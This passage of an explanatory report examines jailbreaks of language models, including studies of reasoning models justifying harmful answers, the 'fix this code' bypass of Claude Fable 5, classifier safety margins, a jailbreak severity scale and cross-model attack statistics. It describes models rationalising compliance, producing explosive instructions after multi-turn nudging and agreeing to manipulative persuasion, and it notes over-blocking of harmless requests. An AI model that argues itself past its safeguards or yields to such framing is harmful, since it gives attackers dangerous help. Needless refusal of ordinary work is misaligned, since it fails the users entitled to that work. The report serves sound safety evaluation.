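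A small amount of safety training reversed most of the damage. Yong and Bach retrained that model with 50 examples of reasoning about safety added to its 1,000 examples of science problems and puzzles. It then refused more than 95% of the harmful requests and did as well as before on tests of mathematics and science. About 37% of its safe answers still came after reasoning that contained an attempted justification. After the training, the model still wrote these arguments but was less likely to act on them, so a monitor that treated every such argument as a failure would raise many false alarms.

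The second study, *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), found self-justification in a larger share of failures. It tested several reasoning models on 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection for testing resistance to jailbreaks. One automated judge decided whether each answer was harmful, and another decided whether the model's reasoning had identified the risk. The reasoning had done so in nearly 80% of the harmful answers analysed, and in 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1.

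Mao and colleagues sorted these cases into three types. In 37% to 41% of them, depending on which model was tested, the model reinterpreted the request as innocent. In 2% to 5%, its reasoning was contradictory or faulty. In the largest group, 57% to 59%, it assumed that adding a warning would make a harmful answer acceptable.

That last group may not count as a model arguing itself out of a refusal, since a model that answers with a warning may just have learned a bad rule about what makes an answer safe. Without this group, self-justification would account for roughly a third of the harmful answers (about 41% of 80%), within Yong and Bach's range of 20% to 60%. The prompts in the second study may also have supplied some of the excuses, since many jailbreaks work by giving the model an innocent reason to answer.

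To reduce the problem, Mao and colleagues had each model rewrite the faulty part of its reasoning while keeping the part that recognised the harm, then trained the model on the corrected versions. For Qwen3-32B, the average attack success rate over five safety tests fell from 39.81% to 6.13%, while the average score on reasoning tests barely changed, from 85.77% to 84.91%. Prompts from an automated jailbreaking method still succeeded 17.07% of the time, down from 80.43%.

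Attackers can also deliberately elicit such justifications. In *Self-Persuasion*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) had models give reasons for a harmful act before asking them to carry it out, and the average success rate was 84%. The journal version, *Exploring Cognitive Vulnerabilities* (2025), shows that they tested five older models and made six attempts per request.

The high rates in the two October studies don't apply to current commercial models. Yong and Bach's rates came from models whose developers had added reasoning training without enough safety training, and both studies found that the problem could largely be fixed. Neither study tested nudging. Yong and Bach's requests were all explicit, and justifying an answer to an explicit request is different from offering explosives instructions unasked after 25 turns of encouragement.

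The studies do make it more plausible that Claude's own reasoning contributed to the result of its conversation. If a model can justify answering a stranger by imagining that the stranger is a security professional, it could easily treat a friendly tester's project as legitimate research. One way to test this would be to replay the conversation with the model's reasoning switched off.

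## An ordinary request that did what a refused one could not

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote instructions for an explosive after about 25 turns with Mindgard's tester. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got past the guardrails of a newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, with a routine programming request. Fable 5 had refused to review some code for security issues, but it complied when the researchers asked it to fix the code. The US government heard about the technique, and Anthropic suspended the model for every user three days after releasing it.

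### From release to suspension and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were one model with two sets of safeguards, as were their successors in version 5.1. Mythos 5, the less restricted version, went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

The most detailed description of Amazon's test comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle reports of software flaws. Anthropic gave her the research paper privately and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use) and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. They first asked three Anthropic models, Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, to look for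 security problems in the code, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked it to "fix this code", and it complied. The researchers took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that test the patches.

On Friday 12 June the Department of Commerce imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. The order barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using either model and made no exception for Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

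On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to selected US organisations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

### Why fixing code includes finding its flaws

A model can't fix a vulnerability without finding it. Once it has written a patch, anyone can compare the old code with the new and see where the flaw was. To check the patch, a programmer writes a test that triggers the flaw in the old version but not in the new one. That test helps a defender, but it also shows how to trigger the flaw, which is the first part of an attack. Anthropic acknowledges that attackers can sometimes use a security patch to work out an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of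 a vulnerability.

This overlap may explain a difference between the two accounts of the test. Moussouris mentions only scripts for testing patches, while Anthropic says that in one case Fable 5 produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. They may be describing the same script.

The request worked the same way as the one for the projectionist's running order, because finding the flaws was part of a legitimate task. In Moussouris's account, nobody flattered the model, claimed special authority or approached the subject in small steps. Someone who read only "fix this code" would have no reason to suspect the user wanted a list of vulnerabilities.

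Amazon's test also included something close to a control, which Mindgard's conversation lacked. The researchers made two requests to the same model about the same code, and it refused only the explicit one. The wording therefore probably caused the difference, although Moussouris doesn't say how many times they tried each request.

The refusal looks inconsistent, since both requests need much of the same analysis. Other researchers had already noticed such inconsistencies. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), which appeared four months before the Amazon case, reports that basing refusals on the content of a request resolves them. But a consistent rule would have to either allow both requests, giving up the protection the refusal was meant to provide, or block both and stop a great deal of ordinary repair work.

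### Whether it was a bypass at all

The government published little of its reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter cited national security but gave no details, and officials had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. There was still good reason for concern, because Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model, so only its safeguards keep those abilities from the public. Days after its release, a three-word request had got round one of those safeguards, and nobody outside Anthropic could easily tell what else the same request might unlock.

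Export controls were a poor fit for this concern because they restrict access by nationality, and a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the order would have left every US citizen free to use the technique.

Moussouris also argues that the controls would hurt defenders more than attackers, because she expects many foreign and openly downloadable models, which US export controls can't restrict, to match Fable and Mythos within months. She cites an earlier mistake as well. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added rules on "intrusion software" that were broad enough to cover reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. Moussouris was in the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions.

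She also denies that the researchers bypassed anything. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she thinks no developer can remove a model's ability to do this without making it worse at repairing code. Willison (2026) quotes an article in *The Atlantic* in which she calls the behaviour "the model working as intended".

Moussouris is well placed to judge what defenders need. She created the first bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) at Microsoft and the Pentagon, and she serves on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic wasn't paying her. But Anthropic chose her, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, so other specialists couldn't check her account. The administration didn't answer her argument on technical grounds. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic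 crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that it described the outside researcher Anthropic had consulted as a "radical Democrat".

Her argument shows that "fix this code" is a legitimate request. It is less convincing as proof that nothing was bypassed, because Fable 5 had just refused to look for the same flaws. Anthropic takes a position between hers and the government's. It accepts that the researchers got past a safeguard, but says the work was harmless and the safeguard blocked it by design.

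Anthropic's main evidence is its finding that many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it names, even the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Alex Stamos, a security expert who had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, likewise told Axios that Amazon's findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models.

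If that is right, Amazon's results gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get. But the comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, which Anthropic had earlier described as minor and relatively simple. A more important test would have been to ask Fable 5 to fix code containing a flaw that only it could find, because the same three-word request can be used on any code. Neither of Anthropic's accounts of the episode reports such a test.

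### The safety margin

Safety classifiers are one layer of Fable 5's guardrails and a large part of what keeps users from its most dangerous abilities. When a classifier blocks a request, it looks to the user as if the model refused. After the redeployment, Anthropic published a list of what these classifiers are supposed to block. The list divides cybersecurity work into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
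|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
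| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

"Dual-use" work is useful to both attackers and defenders. For example, professionals carry out break-in tests with the owner's permission, but the same steps without permission are a crime. A classifier can't verify that permission from the text of a conversation.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls them the safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 1, and nearly all harmful requests score above 0.7. A threshold of 0.7 would miss the occasional harmful request that scores 0.6. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would catch it, but would also block harmless requests that score between 0.4 and 0.7. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

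The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a user finds wording that lowers any request's score by 0.2. A harmful request that scored 0.8 now scores 0.6, and the classifier still blocks it. A probably harmless request that scored 0.5 now scores 0.3 and gets through. The jailbreak works, but only for a request that Anthropic would have been fairly comfortable allowing.

This reasoning depends on the score reflecting how dangerous the answer will be. A score based only on the request "fix this code" mainly reflects how ordinary the task looks, and it looks the same whether the code contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that only a few experts could find. A classifier that checks the model's output has more information, because the patch shows what the flaw was. Anthropic says its classifiers detect potentially harmful outputs as well as requests. Even then, whether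 a flaw is high-risk or low-risk depends on whether other models could have found it, which a classifier can't learn from the conversation.

The Amazon case is also harder to place in Anthropic's categories than the company suggests. Anthropic classes fixing known vulnerabilities as benign and finding ones that other models can find as low-risk, the category that overlaps most with the safety margin. But it classes writing exploits as high-risk and says it blocks models from generating them automatically. The list makes an exception for finding vulnerabilities when other models can do the same, but not for writing exploits, so the single demonstration arguably fell outside the margin, however easily Haiku 4.5 could reproduce it.

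The wide margin had a visible drawback from the start. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, written in the week of the launch, described Fable 5's filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. A writer at the security newsletter Resilient Cyber later asked Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks, and the classifier blocked the request.

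In biology, too, restricted work can be part of a legitimate job. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, scientists looking for a treatment sometimes have to produce the dangerous compounds that cause the disease. Anthropic's own tests indicate that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities in this field that they couldn't find anywhere else.

### Minor, narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks

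Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets a request from the safety margin, or sometimes an ambiguous one, past the classifiers, but the core harmful tasks stay blocked. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful task. Anthropic usually considers these low to moderate in severity, because the attacker still has to find other ways to do the rest. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks with the same technique.

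The company classed Amazon's technique as minor, along with every other Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June. It also said that no one had found a universal jailbreak, although internal teams, the US and UK governments and private companies had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards before the launch.

These categories describe what a jailbreak has been shown to unlock, which may be less than it could unlock. A researcher who tests a technique only on simple flaws will have demonstrated a minor jailbreak, even if the technique would also work on serious flaws. This matters particularly for a request as general as "fix this code". To show that it is a narrow harmful or universal jailbreak, a researcher would have to get harmful results with it, and a responsible one may prefer to report it before going that far.

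Anthropic expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually, and doubts that any developer can make a model completely resistant. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a mathematical proof that supports this doubt. Published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST, it shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. The proof doesn't establish how long an attacker would need to find a successful prompt or how much harm that prompt would allow. Developers can still make jailbreaks rarer, narrower in scope and harder to develop.

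That is Anthropic's stated aim for Fable 5, and the company relies on monitoring to catch the attacks that succeed. To make that monitoring possible, it required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days, which it says hurt its relationships with them.

### The repair

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour in Amazon's report, and that any attempt would only weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic also says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris was therefore wrong that the technique couldn't be blocked, but right that blocking it would make the model less useful to defenders.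 Anthropic gives no false positive rate, so the size of this effect is unclear.

The 99% figure applies to one technique and doesn't cover the many other programming tasks that require a model to notice flaws. Repeated attempts could also get through. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. But a classifier tends to treat similar requests alike, and dozens of blocked requests from one account should attract attention.

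When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. For harmless requests this is a sensible compromise, because the user still gets an answer, though from a weaker model. But in Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and demonstrate the same exploit, so blocking Fable 5 does little to keep those flaws from an attacker. Blocking can make a difference only with flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss, and Anthropic's comparison didn't include any.

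Outside testers have examined the safeguards, with good results for Fable 5. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new versions and agreed that they are extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI also verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic doesn't claim that. Four weeks after the redeployment, FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers, published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, but the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests.

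### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Part of the dispute in June arose because Anthropic and the government had no shared way to describe a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic considered the technique minor, while the government treated it as grounds for withdrawing a product. After the redeployment, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, a rating system it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It was modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10.

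The CJS scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on scores for four properties, which Anthropic calls axes.

| Axis | What it measures | What gets a high score | What gets a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Output at the level of an expert, or a large saving of time for experts | Output that existing tools or weaker models can match |
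| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack the technique works on | Many different tasks | A single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | Success on the first or second try | Skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | A public technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted researcher |

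If G, B, W and D are the scores on the four axes, the total is

G + B + W + D,

and a table converts this total into a level. There is one exception. If G is zero, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0, whatever the other scores would have been. The calculated level is also a minimum. Assessors can raise it, for instance because the model found a critical flaw in widely used software or because no fix will be ready soon, but they can't lower it.

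Adding the scores makes sense if each one works like a logarithm, which seems to be what Anthropic means by calling the scale "logarithmic in spirit". Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the underlying quantities, so one extra point on any axis would multiply the danger by the same factor. But this assumes that a step in discoverability matters as much as a step in capability gain, and only evidence from real attacks could show whether it does.

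On the scale, a conversation that takes 25 turns of skilled persuasion would score low for ease of weaponization, while a single ordinary request would score high. That seems reasonable for attacks carried out by hand. But this axis measures human effort, so an automated method such as Crescendo could score high even if each attack takes many turns. The scale applies only to cybersecurity, so it can't be used to rate Mindgard's explosives conversation.

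### The same behaviour at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in Log4j, which a vast number of programs use to log their activity. The flaw became public in December 2021, and Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding it then, when no other tool could. The capability gain is high, so scoring continues to the other axes. If the technique works only on this one vulnerability, it scores nothing for breadth, but the scores for ease and discoverability still count. Assessors could also raise the final level, because Anthropic lists a new and critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so.

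Suppose someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds the same flaw. Log4Shell is famous and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The technique may be easier to use and better known than it would have been in 2021, but neither score counts any longer. The model has done the same thing in both cases, but the level has fallen because the tools available to everyone else have improved.

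By the same rule, Amazon's technique would be rated CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models could match everything in the report. The prompt is now public and very simple, but neither fact affects the rating if the capability gain is zero. The rating therefore depends on the comparison with other models, including which models the assessor picks and which flaws they try to find. If "fix this code" had led Fable 5 to even one serious flaw that the others missed, the technique could have scored well above zero on several axes.

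Measuring against existing tools makes sense because blocking information that anyone can get elsewhere protects nobody. But one weakly guarded product can then lower the ratings of jailbreaks of other products. FAR.AI's testers got Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to help with attacks for less than $300 each. If assessors count what those models provide after a cheap jailbreak as an existing tool, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that gives the same help would have no capability gain. If they count only what the models provide without a jailbreak, the rating would be higher. The draft counts "comparable publicly deployed resources", which could mean either.

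### What critics say, and what has happened since July

The most detailed criticism comes from Resilient Cyber, which considers the four axes a solid foundation but doubts that the companies being rated should own the scale. Some software makers who score their own vulnerabilities face the same doubts about their credibility. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body to own the scale, ideally OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance and is already developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System. Resilient Cyber's writer is a founding member of that project and so has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is sound regardless. In June, Anthropic ran the comparison that supported rating the technique as minor, and it had an obvious reason to want that rating.

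Resilient Cyber also argues that the scale leaves out where a model is running. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's servers on its own than in one that answers customers' questions. CVSS has a similar weakness. Its basic score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected machine. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that using that score alone to choose which flaws to fix was no better than choosing at random. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since stopped using CVSS to set its repair deadlines. Officials could misuse a CJS level in the same way if they took it as a complete measure of risk.

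Researchers who report jailbreaks have a more practical complaint about how developers respond. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, which Gleave co-wrote drawing on experience of leading FAR.AI, says that developers listen to reports but dispute how severe the findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. A common scale could help with disputes about severity if someone other than the developer can assign the score, but it would do less about when, or whether, developers act. Anthropic has promised to start deploying countermeasures immediately for the most severe class of jailbreaks and has opened a programme through which researchers can report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, but it still decides which reports qualify.

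The idea has spread beyond Anthropic since July. On 10 November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed its own CVSS-style system for rating jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's axes. The proposal may well have grown out of the July draft, since Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all joined the Forum, according to announcements on its *Publications* page.

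The Forum's version is still a proposal, and no government appears to have adopted either scale. Moving the work to the Forum would stop a single developer from setting the rules for rating jailbreaks and reduce the risk that each company invents its own ratings. It would not satisfy Resilient Cyber's main objection, because the Forum's members would still be grading jailbreaks of their own products.

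## How resistance differs between models and versions

To find out which of two models is harder to lead past its guardrails, a tester has to run the same attacks on both and judge the replies the same way. Even then, the ranking can depend on the judge, the type of attack and settings that most users never see.

### Fifteen models under the same attacks

Cisco's May 2026 report, the source of the 8% to 88% range mentioned earlier, is one of the broadest comparisons of closed models. It covers 15 models, counting Grok 4.1 Fast twice, once with reasoning off and once with it on. Cisco tested each model with 2,006 single-message prompts and about 466 multi-turn attacks, grouped into about 97 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies.

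| Developer | Success rates of the multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning 88.3%, with reasoning 43.5% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro 73.4% |
| Amazon | Nova Micro 30.9%, Nova Lite 28.9%, Nova 2 Lite 7.9% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 24.7%, GPT-5.2 23.5%, GPT-5.4 Nano 12.6%, GPT-5.4 Mini 12.2% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 16.2%, Haiku 4.5 13.5%, Sonnet 4.6 13.4%, Sonnet 4.5 13.0%, Opus 4.5 11.2% |

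The single-message test produced a different order. GPT-5.4 gave way to only 2.7% of single messages, and Gemini 3 Pro to 18.1%. Amazon's models did comparatively worse on this test than on the multi-turn one. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate of successful multi-turn attacks of any model, but 34.1% of single messages worked on it. A buyer would therefore rank it far below GPT-5.4 on single-message results alone, but well above it on multi-turn results alone.

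Cisco treats the gap between a model's single-turn and multi-turn attack success rates as a warning sign, but the two tests used different prompts, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of extra turns. Nova 2 Lite's low multi-turn rate may not be due to resistance alone. A small model can lose track of a conversation, as the free version of Gemini seemed to do in the poem test, and a judge would score that as a failed attack.

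Cisco sorted the multi-turn attacks into five strategies. Crescendo, the closest to open-ended nudging, had the lowest average success rate at 20.0%, and role-play had the highest at 29.9%. The other three were misdirection, rewording a request after a refusal, and splitting a request into parts. Within every strategy, the most and least vulnerable models were at least 79 percentage points apart, so success depended far more on the model than on the strategy.

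These rates are for the models alone, without the system prompts and content filters of a finished product. Cisco also picked its prompts partly for their high success rates, so the figures show how the models compare under difficult attacks, not how often ordinary users get restricted content. The weakest part of the test is how it judged whether an attack succeeded. Cisco used labels from its own testing pipeline and didn't describe how the pipeline assigned them or how often people would agree with them.

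In its summary of the results, Cisco observes that the gap between single-message and multi-turn rates tends to be wider at companies whose public statements emphasise capability, and narrower at those that emphasise safety. It saw the same tendency in *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), its earlier test of eight models that anyone can download, where multi-turn rates were two to ten times the single-message rates and reached 92.8% on Mistral Large-2. The evidence is too limited to support a general rule, because the newer test covers only five companies, two of them through a single model each, and deciding what each company's statements emphasise takes judgement. Cisco also sells the kind of protection it recommends in the summary, which runs outside the model.

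### The 88% and biological weapons

In July 2026, The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* cited a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns, by gradually steering the conversation around the models' restrictions. The article's headline added that success rates "hit 88%", the same figure as the top of Cisco's range.

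That figure is for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off, which isn't one of the three chatbots in the story. It comes from the May test, which covered many kinds of harm. Cisco appears to have published no separate success rate for biological weapons, and its May data were almost certainly too limited to give a reliable one for each model. Most subject categories had about five attacks per model, so one more success would raise a model's rate in a category by about 20 points.

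For the conversations about biological weapons, The Next Web doesn't say which exact versions were tested, how many attempts were made, who or what judged the answers, or whether the products' filters were active. The story is evidence that skilled testers could get some information on the subject from all three chatbots, but it can't show which was the most resistant or how useful the information would have been to an attacker. The article also reports that by 2024, OpenAI's internal testing had shown that extended questioning could persuade ChatGPT to give increasingly dangerous biological guidance, which is separate evidence that the weakness is real.

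### A ranking that changes with the judge

MultiBreak, the collection of scripted conversations, allows a stricter comparison than Cisco's because every model receives the same user messages. Song and colleagues ran it on five models, with one attempt per conversation, and had four automated judges score the replies.

| Model | Llama Guard | GPT-4o mini | Qwen3Guard | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
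| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 83.3% | 26.6% | 73.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.1% | 48.0% | 75.2% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.8% | 80.4% | 68.0% | 59.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2% | 63.0% | 58.6% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67.7% | 69.6% | 54.7% | 58.6% |

The DeepSeek model is the most vulnerable of the five when Llama Guard is the judge, but the least vulnerable, by more than 20 points, when GPT-4o mini is the judge.

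Song and colleagues collected human ratings, and for each model, one of the two main judges matched those ratings more often than the other did. Using that judge's figure for each model gives rates between 68% and 83%, a much narrower range than the one in the table. But for DeepSeek and Qwen, even the better judge agreed with people only slightly more than expected by chance. The test shows that many of these scripts work on all five models, but it is poor evidence about which model is the most resistant.

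The choice of scripts may also have affected the ranking. Song and colleagues selected the scripts using a set of models that included some from the Llama and Qwen families, which would tend to make those families look weaker than models not used in the selection.

Models might differ in resistance partly because they refuse in different ways. In the transcripts, Llama 3.1 tended to refuse briefly and stop there. GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 seldom refused outright, and after a warning they usually kept discussing the subject, for instance by offering a safer version of what the user wanted. Song and colleagues think this may make them more vulnerable to multi-turn attacks. This is plausible because an attacker who works in small steps needs material to refer back to, and a one-line refusal doesn't provide any. Llama's rate is also lower than GPT-4.1 mini's under all four judges. But the two models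 differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested the same model with both styles of refusal.

### How large a difference chance can produce

Two versions of one model are often much closer together than models from different companies, so chance becomes a bigger problem. Suppose a team runs 200 conversations on each version, and 12 succeed on the older one (6%) and 20 on the newer one (10%). If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n is the number of conversations per version, an approximate 95% interval for the true difference is

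p₂ − p₁ ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

Here the square root is about 0.027, which gives 4 points plus or minus 5.3, or roughly −1 to 9. The newer version could be slightly safer or considerably less safe, so the test doesn't show which version is safer. The observed rise from 6% to 10% is a two-thirds increase, but the test doesn't justify a headline claiming that attacks have become two-thirds more successful. The team would need about 720 conversations per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 6% and 10%.

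The formula also assumes that the conversations are independent. If the 200 conversations are really 20 scripts run ten times each, they contain less information, because a script that works once will probably work again. With m runs per script and a correlation of ρ between runs of the same script, the n conversations are worth only about

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ten runs per script and a correlation of 0.3, the 200 conversations are worth about 54.

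Using the same scripts on both versions can have the opposite effect. Suppose 200 different scripts produce the same totals of 12 and 20, and ten of them succeed on both versions. Then two scripts worked only on the older version and ten only on the newer one. If the versions were equally resistant, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The totals alone are inconclusive, but this split would be moderately good evidence that the newer version is less resistant.

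### Successive versions in Cisco's test

Cisco's test includes four pairs of a model and a later version of it. The intervals below come from the formula above, with about 466 attacks per model.

| Older and newer version | Older | Newer | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 23.5% | 24.7% | +1.2 | −4.3 to 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | 13.0% | 13.4% | +0.4 | −4.0 to 4.7 |
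| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 11.2% | 16.2% | +5.0 | 0.6 to 9.4 |
| Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite | 28.9% | 7.9% | −21.0 | −25.8 to −16.2 |

Only Amazon's change is clear. The rise for Claude Opus is barely statistically significant, and Cisco calculated its margins of error as if every attack were independent, even though it ran nearly five per conversation. If attacks in the same conversation had a correlation of 0.1, the confidence interval for Opus would include zero, although an analysis that paired the attacks might narrow it again. One borderline result among four comparisons is also unsurprising.

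How much progress a developer appears to have made can depend on which test it reports. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the success rate of single messages fell from 4.7% to 2.7%, but the multi-turn rate did not fall. With 2,006 prompts per model, chance would not easily explain the single-message drop.

### Harmful persuasion, six months apart

A test by the non-profit FAR.AI found much larger changes between versions, in both directions. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated a test from August 2025 on newer models. The test instructs a model to persuade someone of a stated position, gives it that person's first reply, and measures whether the model tries, not whether the persuasion would work. The positions range from harmless opinions about food to support for terrorism and child abuse.

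In August 2025, even the most cautious model tried to persuade people in about a quarter of the clearly harmful cases. By February 2026, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had rates near zero. Gemini 3 Pro complied with about 90% of the requests, up from 35% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 12 models in the original study, only Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini, both small and old, complied more often than Gemini 3 Pro.

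Every request spelled out the harmful position, so the test didn't directly measure nudging. The results do show that a new version can be more or less resistant than the one before it. Gemini 3 Pro was weak in both this test and Cisco's multi-turn test, while Claude Opus 4.5 was strong in both. But the results for GPT-5.4 and Nova 2 Lite show that doing well on one kind of test doesn't guarantee doing well on the other.

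The size of Gemini's decline depends on how the researchers ran the test. When they removed two sentences from the instructions, one calling the exercise a research study and one urging the model to persuade as if its life depended on it, compliance was 75%. With the model's reasoning set to high instead of low, compliance was about 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 35%, so at the high setting the new version would have looked like a modest improvement. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at both settings.

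Other evidence supports the view that Gemini 3 Pro had become more willing to manipulate people. Kowal and colleagues note that Google's own safety report found an increase over earlier models. They also tested Gemini 3 Flash, the smaller model of the same generation, which complied less often than Gemini 3 Pro. In the Gemini 2 series, the smaller model had complied more often. Results for one model are therefore a poor guide to how closely related models will behave.

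### What developers report about their own versions

Developers, unlike outsiders, can compare versions of a model with and without the safeguards around it. Their published results don't show steady improvement everywhere.

According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests of harmful requests. It gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. Safety instructions in the claude.ai app's system prompt improved the results, so people using the app and people using the model without those instructions could reach different conclusions about the same version.

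Anthropic also describes the overall performance of a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, as comparable to that of its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. But it reports that Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier in a conversation, an improvement that matters for nudging. An attack success rate could miss this change. If both versions eventually refuse, a test that records only the outcome gives them the same score, even though the one that raises concerns sooner will have disclosed less before refusing.

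OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer sequences of steps, and credits new training techniques. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The remaining 8.5% and 41% aren't quite attack success rates, because a reply can avoid refusing and still contain nothing harmful.

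The 59% is also misleading about GPT-5.6 Sol as a product. For that generation, OpenAI put much of its effort into protections around the model, including classifiers that check its internal activations for signs of cyberattacks. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards held up in FAR.AI's tests in July. The move to Astra may therefore have made less difference to an attacker than the two refusal rates suggest.

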